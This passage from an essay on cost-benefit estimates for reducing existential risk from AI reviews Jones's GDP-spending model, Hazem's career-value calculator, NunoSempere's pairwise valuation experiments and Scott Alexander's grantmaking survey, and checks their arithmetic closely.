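u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

The left side is the well-being a person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the gain from spending that dollar on safety, which is the fall in the probability of extinction times the value of the life at stake. As long as the right side is larger, the person should spend more.

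Jones rearranges the condition to give s, the share of income that should go to safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk, v is the value of the rest of a life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests a cautious 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, since $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The product of the three is 1.8%.

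To get more exact results, Jones assumes that each extra dollar removes a little less risk than the one before, and that some risk remains however much people spend.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
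| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

With the baseline inputs, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP a year |
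|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

More effective spending can reduce the recommended amount, as the 12.5% row illustrates, because less money then does most of the job.

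Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges above. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

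#### An apparent error in the units

These shares look too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The recommended program therefore costs four times as much as it is worth, and more than the $100,000 that Jones gives as the value of removing the entire risk.

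The cause seems to be a mismatch in the units of time. For each person, the equations count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtract only one year of lost well-being. If both cover ten years, the baseline recommendation is zero spending, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety.

Higher risks would still justify large sums. With consistent units, the model's optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Neither risk is outlandish, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the baseline inputs do not support Jones's more striking claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify such spending.

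The rough figure of 1.8% has the same problem. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, calculates it in dollars as 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person. Jones defines the 0.01 for spending over the whole period, so with a ten-year period this is $100 per person a year, a little over 0.1% of GDP, or $34 billion a year for the whole country. That would still be a huge increase, since Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), gives an estimate of just over $100 million for worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024.

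#### How well the money works

The effectiveness of spending has the least evidence behind it of any input. Regulators routinely value a life at about $10 million, and surveys at least give a range for the risk. Jones gives no source for the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. In conference slides from August 2025, Jones marks the simple argument from the value of life as incomplete because it leaves out how effective mitigation is. Lashkari puts two question marks over the 0.01.

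Jones's baseline is very pessimistic compared with other estimates. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so spending a year of it to remove 25 basis points of risk costs $1.2 trillion per basis point. NunoSempere's median price for technical safety research is $26.7 million per basis point, less than 1/40,000 of that. Cutting risk by one basis point saves 34,000 American lives in expectation, worth $340 billion at $10 million each. Because that value is below Jones's price and above NunoSempere's, the United States should buy no basis points at the first price and as many as it can find at the second.

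Scale explains part of the gap. NunoSempere priced the past work of a small field, and nobody could spend $30 trillion as well as the first billion. But Jones's curve barely reflects these diminishing returns, since the first basis point costs about $870 billion, not much less than the average of $1.2 trillion. If a few good projects are cheap, as seems likely, some spending is worthwhile even at a 1% risk, though perhaps far less than 1% of GDP.

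A break-even calculation does not require a curve. Jones concludes in a slide deck that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. At $10 million a life, that spending breaks even if it saves 10,000 American lives in expectation, which requires cutting extinction risk by only 0.3 basis points. A reader who doubts the model can still ask whether $100 billion would reduce the risk by that much.

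It is also unclear what the money would buy. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically. Most of the cost would be lost growth, not research budgets. Lashkari likewise notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops. Jones's figures therefore cover much more than alignment research, so a fund cannot use them to decide what one more research project is worth.

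#### What governments pay to prevent extinction

The usual evidence for the value of a life comes from areas like car and airline safety, where a few people die at a time and the country that pays gets most of the benefit. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) doubts that the same price applies to extinction. To use that price, Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

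Chevalier compares this price with what the United States has spent on defense against asteroids. The chance that an asteroid devastates the country in a given year is about 2.4 in a million, counting both planet-wide disasters and smaller impacts that hit the United States. Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk, which cuts it by about 12 in a million over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation. The program cost around $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life.

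Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, which is $10 million minus the value of the ten years a person lives before the risk arrives. At a tenth of that figure, optimal spending in the baseline case is zero even under Jones's published equations.

The asteroid figure is better evidence of what governments will pay than of what they should pay. Chevalier suggests that people may mind extinction less than the sum of the deaths it would cause, or that they may struggle to judge very small probabilities. The second explanation fits better with a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's top priority. Each country also has a reason to spend too little, because it can benefit from other countries' spending. The price per life also depends on Chevalier's guess that NASA's program removed half the risk. If it had removed a tenth, the price would be about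 $3.7 million.

### One career in GiveWell-equivalent dollars

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. A GiveWell-equivalent dollar is the good done by giving those charities one dollar. Hazem (2026) used this unit in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* to value one early career in AI safety research. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between such a career and founding a company to donate its profits.

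The main estimate is $13.6 million, equivalent to the good the student could do by giving GiveWell's charities an average of $5.1 million a year. Hazem meant it to be skeptical and published a calculator that lets readers change the inputs.

The calculator assumes that each doubling of total safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk from AI. Hazem expects to graduate in 2029 and work for 3.6 years, until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of what people can. Data on Norwegian academics suggest that the less productive half publish 30% as much as the average researcher. Hazem uses that rate for the first two years and 70% after that, which gives 1.7 years of average-quality research. The field's total by then is about 15,000 years.

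Hazem then counts only 30% of the career's effect, a judgment call meant to reflect that someone equally good might otherwise have taken the job. Applications to the MATS program are growing by 80% a year, while the number of working researchers grows by 25%. This suggests that some posts have no equally good candidate waiting, but the growth rates aren't enough to calculate a percentage.

Most of the 90 billion people at stake have not been born yet. Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. On those assumptions, humanity can expect another 50 generations, or 165 billion people. Halving this to account for the chance that an AI catastrophe would not be permanent gives about 83 billion, close to the calculator's 90 billion.

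The published inputs do not reproduce the headline.

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of a doubling | log₂(1 + 1.7 / 15,000) | 0.000164 |
| Relative cut in risk | 1 − 0.95^0.000164 | 0.00084% |
| Absolute cut | × 0.75% | 6.3 in 100 million |
| Counterfactual cut | × 30% | 1.9 in 100 million |
| Lives saved | × 90 billion | 1,700 |
| Value | × $4,000 | $6.8 million |

Multiplying the inputs directly, as if 1.7 / 15,000 were the fraction of a doubling, gives only 1,150 lives and $4.6 million. Hazem mentions a 7% reduction per doubling instead of 5% in a reply to a commenter, but that would raise the table's result only to $9.6 million. The headline figure is almost exactly twice $6.8 million, so the calculator may have omitted the 50% chance that a catastrophe is permanent, though the match could be a coincidence.

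For the yearly figure, Hazem also values a donation at 74% of its face value. This allows for the small chance of catastrophe and for the possibility that a child saved by a donation might have survived anyway, because Hazem expects AGI to end global poverty within a few years if it goes well. Dividing $13.6 million by 0.74 and then by 3.6 years gives the $5.1 million a year, and starting from $6.8 million gives about $2.5 million.

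A more serious problem is the 0.75% risk, which Hazem attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A member of the group replied that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and that the 2026 forecast of AGI's arrival that Hazem cited did not exist. In an update dated May 18, 2026, still at the top of the newest version of the post, Hazem accepts both corrections and cannot say where the 0.75% came from. Hazem had used the AI model Claude to find sources and had probably not checked the number. Hazem left the article unchanged but warns that other numbers are probably wrong too. Hazem endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply, and advises anyone using the calculator to enter their own numbers.

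Replacing Hazem's 0.75% with 25% raises the estimate from $6.8 million to about $226 million. The member of Samotsvety thought the other inputs looked about right, and had separately reached an estimate in the same range as the corrected one. Hazem's 0.75% is very cautious compared with Samotsvety's forecast. Hazem also cites a forecasting tournament in which domain experts put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, but skilled forecasters put it at 0.38%, about half of Hazem's figure.

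The result is therefore not a true lower bound, and some of the other inputs aren't cautious either. Nobody has measured the 5% or the 30%, and both could be much lower. Most of the value comes from future generations. If only the 8 billion people alive today counted, the career would be worth $0.6 million, and donating a little over $0.2 million a year would match it. The calculator also leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm.

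The evidence on the two sides of the comparison also differs in quality. GiveWell relies on field studies, and Claire Zabel, commenting on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* in 2025, noted that one of them took eight years, longer than most of the AI safety field had existed. Zabel added that estimates for AI safety go out of date quickly, since research areas can go in and out of fashion within a few years and an election can change what a policy group can achieve. Expressing both in GiveWell-equivalent dollars therefore treats a guess about AI as if it were as reliable as a measured effect on malaria.

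### Years of life per year of work

An estimate from April 2026 counts years of life instead of lives. Its author spent a couple of hours on it and compared a deliberately low case with a middle one.

| Input | Low case | Middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Chance that the field succeeds | 1% | 50% |
| Cut in risk if it does | 1% | 5% |
| Years of life the field saves | 8.3 million | 12.5 billion |
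| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years each one works | 20 | 5 |
| Years of life saved per year of work | About 40 | 1 million |

In the low case, 8.3 billion people each have 40 years left and extinction would come in 30 years, so only the last ten years of each life are at stake. In the middle case, people have 60 years left and extinction would come in ten, so 415 billion years of life are at stake. Population growth in the meantime adds 89 billion.

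If 40 years of life count as one life, a researcher in the low case saves about one life a year. A donor who gives £3,000 a year to effective charities saves slightly more, at the estimate's price of £2,500 per life. In the middle case, the researcher saves 25,000 lives a year, or one for every five minutes of work, and a donor would need to give £62.5 million a year to match that. The author also planned a high case, in which people live until the heat death of the universe and the population grows by 2% a year, but dropped it because the numbers were too large to calculate.

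The middle case is about 25,000 times the low one. The largest factor, 250, comes from the guess about how much risk the whole field removes, which is 1 basis point in the low case and 250 in the middle case. The amount of work that goes into the result adds a factor of 16, and the years of life at stake add a factor of 6.

The estimate also leaves out the probability of extinction. Multiplying the years at stake by 5% is correct only if the risk falls by five percentage points. If it falls by 5% of its existing level, and that level is 10%, the middle case drops from a million years to 100,000.

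One reader asked whether most safety researchers work on making products safe to sell, which might do little to prevent extinction. The author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 researchers do useful work can adjust the numbers. Counting fewer researchers raises the average estimated value of each one, because the estimate fixes the field's total effect in advance. This is reasonable only for someone who would have guessed the same total knowing that so few people contributed to it.

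### Average and marginal impact

Dividing the field's total effect by the number of researchers gives the average impact of a researcher. A student deciding whether to join the field, or a fund deciding whether to pay for one more researcher, needs to know the marginal impact, which is how much more the field achieves with that person than without them.

The two are usually different. In a discussion of an earlier career estimate from 2022, a commenter argued that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have, because people tend to do the most useful work first. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of research cuts the risk by a similar relative amount, perhaps 5% to 10%. Hazem's 5% comes from this suggestion.

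If R₀ years of research leave the risk at p₀, then under this rule the risk after R years is

p(R) = p₀ × (1 − r)^log₂(R / R₀)

where r is the cut per doubling. With r at 5%, the next year of research removes about 0.074 / R of the remaining risk. Marginal impact therefore falls as the field grows, much as in the logarithmic model of microdooms.

Suppose research starts to matter after the first 100 years of work and the field has now reached 15,000. The total has then doubled 7.2 times, removing 31% of the original risk. The average year of work removed about 0.002% of the original risk, but the next will remove only about 0.00034%, a sixth as much. If the same ratio held in the April 2026 estimate, an additional researcher in the middle case would save about 160,000 years of life per year of work instead of a million. The ratio depends on the starting point. If research starts to matter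 after 1,000 years of work instead of 100, the average year removed only about three times as much risk as the next one will.

Marginal impact can also exceed the average. If a safety method is useless until all of its parts exist, the researcher who supplies the last part adds more than the earlier ones did. Someone replying to the commenter argued that nobody can determine exactly how results depend on talent, and that the relationship may well include jumps of this kind. That is a good reason to distrust the 5% figure, but not a reason to prefer the average. Across a whole field with many separate lines of work, diminishing returns are still the more natural guess.

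Even if a few researchers do most of the useful work, a student who doesn't yet know how good they will be can reasonably use the average contribution of people entering the field as an estimate of their own. They should revise that estimate once they have evidence about their own work.

The calculation also depends on who is deciding. Hazem's 30% allows for the chance that another candidate would have taken the same job. A fund that creates a new job should not apply that discount automatically, because the job might not exist without its money. It should instead consider whether another funder would have paid for the job and what the researcher would otherwise have done.

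### $10 million or $5,000 a life

Jones values a life at $10 million, while Hazem uses $4,000. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's summary of Jones objected that if charities can save a life for about $5,000, they save 2,000 times as many lives per dollar as a program that pays $10 million for each one. The commenter added that money spent on global health would almost certainly save lives, whereas money spent on AI might achieve nothing.

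Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was answering a different question. Jones wanted to persuade policymakers, and so used governments' standard method for judging spending on their own citizens' safety. A donor who can help anyone in the world, by contrast, is choosing between causes.

The reply is right about what the two figures mean. The $10 million is a value, the most that Americans would pay to protect themselves, while the $5,000 is a price, what it costs to save someone through the best charities. NunoSempere's example of the headphones makes the same distinction. The value depends on income. Lashkari cites research finding that a 10% higher income raises the value of a statistical life by 5% to 10%, and Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half as large as American ones. The poorest people in the world would pay far less than $10 million because they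 have less money, which doesn't mean that their lives matter less.

Suppose a program would cut the risk of extinction by one basis point for $100 billion. It would save 34,000 American lives in expectation, at $2.9 million each. A government that values its citizens' lives at $10 million each should fund it. Worldwide, the program would save about 800,000 lives, at $125,000 each. A donor who counts only people alive today could save 25 times as many by giving the money to GiveWell's charities, provided they could keep saving lives for $5,000 each. They probably could not, because the cheapest opportunities would run out before they had spent $100 billion.

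A donor who also counts future generations might fund the program after all. With Hazem's 90 billion people at stake, the same basis point saves 9 million lives at about $11,000 each, roughly twice the charities' price. This assumes a 2% chance of extinction from other causes per generation. If the chance were 0.75%, close to the 3% per century that Hazem reports from domain experts, the price would fall below $5,000 per life.

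## Asking researchers how much more one thing is worth than another

Jones and Hazem both start from a formula for how spending or work lowers risk. Another approach is to ask people who know a body of research what it is worth. Many of them will say that one paper is worth ten times as much as another, though few could say how many basis points of risk either paper removed. If their answers are consistent with each other, they define a unit of research value, and a fund can work out later what the unit is worth in dollars or basis points.

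In March 2022, NunoSempere asked six researchers to compare 15 documents because he wanted to create a unit of this kind. Forecasters would then have predicted how the group would value a new project, and funders could have paid for it accordingly. He became more skeptical of the plan when he saw how much the answers conflicted.

### Fifteen documents in pairs

The six researchers, all active in effective altruism, each spent an hour or two comparing documents that ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory. An app showed two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. A sorting algorithm picked the pairs and ruled out circular rankings, in which someone puts A above B, B above C and C above A, but the ratios could still contradict one another.

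To turn the ratios into values, NunoSempere set the value of one document at 1. He picked *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how measures fail once people or machines optimize for them, because it seemed very good and lay near the middle of the range. The value of every other document comes from the chains of answers that connect it to this reference. In his illustration, three chains connect document B to the reference A:

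- B is worth 3 times X, X is worth 2 times Y, and Y is worth 10 times A, so B is worth 60.
- B is worth 5 times N, and N is worth 4 times A, so B is worth 20.
- B is worth 25 times A in a direct comparison.

He then takes the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

The geometric mean suits ratios because it treats an answer ten times too high and an answer ten times too low as equally large errors. The geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10, while their ordinary average is 50.5. NunoSempere also used the geometric mean to combine the values from different researchers.

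The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the documents but not on the size of the gaps. Fin Moorhouse rated the best document about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Gavin Leech's range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Leech defended differences of this size by comparing two of the documents, a stub (a very short wiki article) and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that the stub has 100,000 times fewer readers, covers a subject over 1,000 times less important, and makes 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying the three gives a difference of 11 orders of magnitude. The calculation assumes that value rises in proportion to each factor. If a thousand new points are worth only a hundred times as much as one, the difference shrinks by a factor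 of ten.

Zhang, who also took part, doubted that anyone has good intuitions about such comparisons without long thought. Most of the value of research depends on whether it caused a few specific events, such as a funder making a better decision after reading a report. Some participants were also unsure what "value" meant. For example, Shannon's paper is worth far more if value means its total contribution than if it means how much later someone else would have invented the theory.

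Individual researchers contradicted themselves too. Misha Yagudin valued document M at 2 times L, L at 100 times K, and K at 2 times J, which makes M worth 400 times J. But when comparing M with J directly, Yagudin valued M at 33 times J. Leech tried hard to be consistent, yet the values of one pair of documents differed by a factor of 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used.

### Fitting all the answers at once

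The geometric mean of Yagudin's two figures is 115. But a chain of three answers has three chances to go wrong and a direct comparison has only one, so the two figures don't deserve equal weight. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, proposes a statistical model that takes this into account. Write β_i for the logarithm of the true value of document i, as a given person sees it, and r_ij for that person's answer when they compare i with j. Then

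log r_ij = β_i − β_j + σ ε_ij

Here ε_ij is a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and σ measures how large the person's errors usually are. The reference document has a β of zero. Least squares sets the other values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the answers and the fitted ratios.

Suppose Yagudin had given only the four answers above. The chain gives a ratio about 12 times as large as the direct comparison. Least squares spreads this contradiction evenly over the four answers, dividing each of the three in the chain by the fourth root of 12, or about 1.9, and multiplying the direct answer by the same factor. This makes M worth about 62 times J.

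The method can use any set of comparisons that connects all the documents, including circular ones. *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov, 2024) derives the conditions the network of comparisons must meet for such estimates to converge to the true values as answers accumulate.

Moss applied the model to the March data. For five of the six researchers, σ was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8. Errors of that size would normally leave a loop of four answers inconsistent by a factor of about 6, so Yagudin's factor of 12 is not unusual. Leech's σ was 2.22, which means a typical answer was off by a factor of about nine, but it falls to 0.87 when four outlying answers out of 36 are removed.

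Moss advises participants not to aim for consistency. Someone who calculates each answer from earlier ones adds no new information and hides the contradictions that would have shown how large their errors are. NunoSempere had instead suggested that people adjust their answers until they fit together. Moss's advice is better for measuring what people think, but someone about to spend money based on the answers gains more from finding and resolving contradictions than from keeping the answers independent.

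The averaging method greatly affects the extremes. Moss's fitted values put Leech's range at about 8.7 orders of magnitude instead of 12.6, so the same answers give a ratio between the best and worst documents that is smaller by a factor of several thousand. The model's uncertainty is also large. For Leech, its 95% interval for Shannon's paper runs from 135 to 150,000 times the reference, and for all six researchers together it runs from 44 to 10,740 times.

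Moss was nevertheless impressed by how well the researchers agreed. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the group scored 0.70, and pairs of researchers scored from 0.40 to 0.91. These scores depend heavily on how much the documents differ in value. Suppose every researcher typically misjudges each document's value by a factor of 10. The score will be about 0.8 if the true values typically lie a factor of 100 from the middle value, but about 0.2 if they lie only a factor of 3 from it. Funds rarely choose between options as far apart in value as a forum comment and the founding of information theory, so they can expect much less agreement on the choices they face.

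### Nine grants, valued twice

NunoSempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (September 2022) applies the idea to nine real grants, most of them between $100,000 and $1.1 million. He chose four-year-old grants so that participants would have some evidence of how they had turned out. Six researchers took part, four of them from the first experiment, and each spent about two to three hours.

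Participants estimated how much more valuable each grant was than the others, compared with what would have happened without it. They gave 90% confidence ranges instead of single numbers, and used both the app from March and a tree. In the tree, they compared similar grants with a reference grant, then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. The top of the tree was a reduction in existential risk. One participant put a year of Christiano's work at 0.03%, or 3 basis points, which would let a fund convert every value in that participant's tree into basis points.

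Five people used both methods on all nine grants, giving 45 pairs of 90% ranges. In 19 pairs (42%), the two ranges did not overlap at all, as if the same person had valued a grant at 10 to 100 by one method and 500 to 1,000 by the other. An accurate 90% range misses the true value 10% of the time. Two ranges can fail to overlap only if at least one misses, so at most 20% of pairs should fail to overlap if the ranges are accurate. The ranges were therefore much too narrow. NunoSempere also thought so, and suspected that some participants had given a range for the average outcome instead of for what actually happened.

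After seeing their two sets of estimates side by side, participants made a best guess. About a month later, most of them met for an hour to discuss each grant, and then everyone divided roughly 100 points among the nine. This time the ranges mostly overlapped. For a grant to GovAI, an Oxford group that studies how to govern AI, one participant's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, another's from 48 to 90, and a third's from −16 to 54. The other three ranges lay between 20 and 233.

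#### Whether agreement shows accuracy

Participants may have agreed because they learned from each other, followed the most confident speaker, or avoided an argument. NunoSempere counts the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy and cites Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that rational people who start with the same beliefs and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. But people who reason badly can also agree, so the theorem doesn't help much in deciding whether this group was right.

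The design makes even a weak conclusion uncertain. NunoSempere chose the participants from friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, and gave them a briefing on the grants that included some of his own opinions. The reported results are means before the discussion and medians after it, so a difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that participants changed their minds. Wide ranges also overlap easily. The range from 0.1 to 1,000 would have overlapped with almost any other, while the ranges of 48 to 90 and −16 to 54 overlap only from 48 to 54.

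NunoSempere suggests asking a separate group, or one person with a good record, to value the same grants independently. If two groups that never met gave similar answers, pressure within a group could not explain the agreement, although both might share the same mistaken assumptions. After the March experiment, Leech had proposed an easier safeguard of keeping the estimates made before the discussion and using them to allocate some of the money.

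The Delphi method, which has experts give judgments over several rounds, is a more formal version of the same process. MIT Sloan describes a study that used it to find the most severe AI risks. The rounds are meant to clarify where experts agree and disagree, and a fund needs to know both. If two people's estimates for one grant still differ a hundredfold after discussion, the reason is probably a specific fact or value that more research could examine.

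#### Negative values

NunoSempere had not expected participants to think that some grants did harm. Several did, and the geometric mean he used to average their estimates doesn't work with negative numbers. The geometric mean of 4 and 9 is 6, the square root of their product. The product of −4 and 9 is −36, which has no real square root. The product of −4 and −9 is 36 again, so a grant that two people both rated as harmful would get an average score of positive 6.

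Moss's model also fails for negative values, because negative numbers have no real logarithms. Chains of ratios fail for both zero and negative values. If a grant in the middle of a chain was worth nothing, no multiple of its value equals any nonzero value. If the reference grant did harm, a grant rated "twice as valuable" did twice as much harm.

An ordinary average can handle negative numbers, but only if everyone uses the same unit. Participants can create a shared unit by dividing 100 points among the grants, with zero for a grant that changed nothing. Some found this less painful than comparing pairs. But one extreme answer can dominate the average. If five people give a grant 10 points and the sixth gives it 1,000, the average is 175.

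### The GovAI estimate

A relative value does not include the reasons behind it, so after the discussion NunoSempere estimated GovAI's effect on existential risk step by step. He assumed that GovAI would make a difference if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built artificial general intelligence in Britain before 2030. He first gave each step a single value, then replaced the values with ranges.

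| Step | Single value | 90% range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1–30% | 9.0% |
| If so, someone builds it in Britain | 30% | 10–50% | 25% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80–100% | 89% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1–10 points | 2.6 points |
| Product | 0.162% | | 0.052% |

The post gives different results. For the single values it reports 0.081%, exactly half of 0.162%. NunoSempere put the chance of AGI going well at 50% without GovAI and 55% with it, and he seems to have multiplied by the 50% as well as by the five-point gain. Multiplying by both would be right if GovAI raised the chance by 5% of its original level, to 52.5%.

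For the ranges, NunoSempere reports 0.52%, ten times the 0.052% that his inputs produce, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. He notes that 0.52% is about six times his first result but isn't surprised, because he expects such estimates to vary by roughly a factor of ten. Expecting that much variation makes a tenfold error easy to miss. With the arithmetic corrected, the ranges lower the estimate from 16 basis points to 5 instead of raising it.

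The post then values GovAI's work at $7.2–72 billion by applying Zhang's price of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point to 0.72% instead of 0.52%. The correct value for 0.52% is $5.2–52 billion, and for 0.052% it is $0.52–5.2 billion, about a fourteenth of the published value.

None of these mistakes changes NunoSempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was about $430,000. At $100 million per basis point, removing 0.0043 basis points of risk would justify that cost. With the single values for the first three steps, the grant would need to raise the chance that AGI goes well by only 0.0013 percentage points. NunoSempere assumed five points, more than 3,000 times as much.

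The five points are still the weakest part of the estimate. NunoSempere chose them mostly because GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He calls the figure very crude and could imagine a better estimate anywhere from under 0.5 points to over 5. DeepMind might have hired Dafoe, or someone with similar views, even if GovAI had never existed. The chain also omits GovAI's effects on American or Chinese companies, and the people it trained who went on to work elsewhere.

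Readers can find all of these problems because NunoSempere wrote the steps down. When a participant just gives GovAI 71 points out of 100, nobody can tell whether that person misplaced a decimal point, ignored American companies or had a good reason. The disadvantage of explicit steps is that an error in any of them carries through to the result, and combining several uncertain steps gives a very uncertain answer. NunoSempere came to prefer explicit steps for important decisions and quick relative estimates for minor ones. The experiment took 20 to 40 hours in all, or roughly three to five hours per grant. He estimated that valuing every grant in the effective altruism movement this way would take the equivalent of half to two people working full time each year.

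Ratios, like microdooms, are less likely to change when someone revises their view of how large the future will be. NunoSempere credits this advantage to Ozzie Gooen, who took part in both experiments.

### Prices in trained researchers

The blogger Scott Alexander asked a larger group to value a wider range of things. His *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024) reports answers from readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in making grants. Alexander excluded 11 of the 61 respondents, mostly for failing a question that checked whether they understood the task.

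A dollar means different things to people who manage different amounts of money, so Alexander's unit was the value of one more technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS. Respondents were to imagine a typical graduate, not the last person admitted. Respondents also valued $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker, which gave an exchange rate between researchers and money. The median was $125,000 per researcher, though individual answers varied widely.

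Readers of the survey worked out several other exchange rates from the medians. Together they imply these prices.

| Good | Trained researchers | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A typical policy specialist | 0.7 | $87,000 |
| A typical AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| A maker of good explanatory videos | 2 | $250,000 |
| A technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| An extraordinary policy specialist | 15 | $1.9 million |
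| A 5-point improvement in one large company's safety policy | 20 | $2.5 million |
| A 5-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 | $8.1 million |

Dividing one median in the table by another doesn't give the median of respondents' own ratios. The table's medians imply that a 5-point improvement in US policy is worth as much as 93 typical policy specialists, but there may be no respondent who believed this. Suppose three respondents value the improvement at 10, 65 and 1,000 researchers, and a policy specialist at 0.7, 5 and 0.1 researchers, respectively. Their answers make the improvement worth 14, 13 and 10,000 specialists, so the median ratio is 14. Dividing the median value of the improvement (65) by the median value of a specialist (0.7) gives 93.

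The policy figures drew the strongest objection. One commenter, who admitted to being biased, found it very implausible that a 5-point improvement in US policy was worth only as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker or 13 technical academics. The US government has a budget of about $6 trillion and can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and for much of the hardware they need. Someone who replied mostly agreed, but noted that the best AI think tanks ask for grants of $2–5 million and seem influential. If spending $8 million on think tanks could improve policy by five points, the improvement and the money would be worth the same. Another commenter asked for evidence of that influence.

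Other readers thought the question was the problem. Alexander had defined the improvement in percentiles: the likely outcomes would be centered on a policy that the respondent ranks above 55% of the possible ones, instead of above half. Percentiles give only the order of the policies, not how much better one is than another. One commenter saw little difference between policies in that part of the range and said they would probably take the 32.5 video makers that the survey valued the same as the improvement. Someone who thinks the same five points separate a weak law from an effective one should give a very different answer, and a median of the two answers has no clear meaning.

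At NunoSempere's median price of $26.7 million per basis point of existential risk, the survey's $8.1 million buys a reduction of 0.3 basis points. If risk falls evenly from the worst possible policy to the best, five percentile points are a twentieth of the range, so the whole range would be worth only 6 basis points. Someone who thinks US policy could change existential risk by a full percentage point should value the improvement at 5 basis points, or about $134 million. The price per basis point is very uncertain, but the commenter was probably right that the survey undervalues policy, unless most respondents thought that even the best US policy would make almost no difference.

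Alexander rounded the researcher-to-money rate to $100,000, which a commenter familiar with MATS said was four to five times the cost of adding one person to the program. That would be a strong case for expanding MATS if an added graduate were worth as much as the typical graduate Alexander had asked about, but someone replied that the last person admitted is usually weaker. The cost of adding someone also excludes much of their preparation, which others pay for before the program starts. The first commenter answered that each mentor selects by different criteria, so there is no single ranking of applicants. Even if there were one, the commenter expected an added graduate to be worth at most about 80% of a typical one, which would lower the advantage to between three and four times.

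"Extraordinary" people are even harder to value. The same commenter thought that, among people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher, the best might have more than 10,000 times the impact of the least effective.

Another commenter found a pattern in the individual answers: people who gave a high value to one kind of policy work tended to value other policy work highly too, and the same was true of outreach and technical research. The commenter took this as reassurance that the answers meant something, but added that it does not make the values correct. The same pattern would appear if each respondent simply favored one approach. Alexander found that separating people with policy experience from those with technical experience made little difference to the results, and recommends the figures only as a very rough starting point.

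### Ratings on a five-point scale

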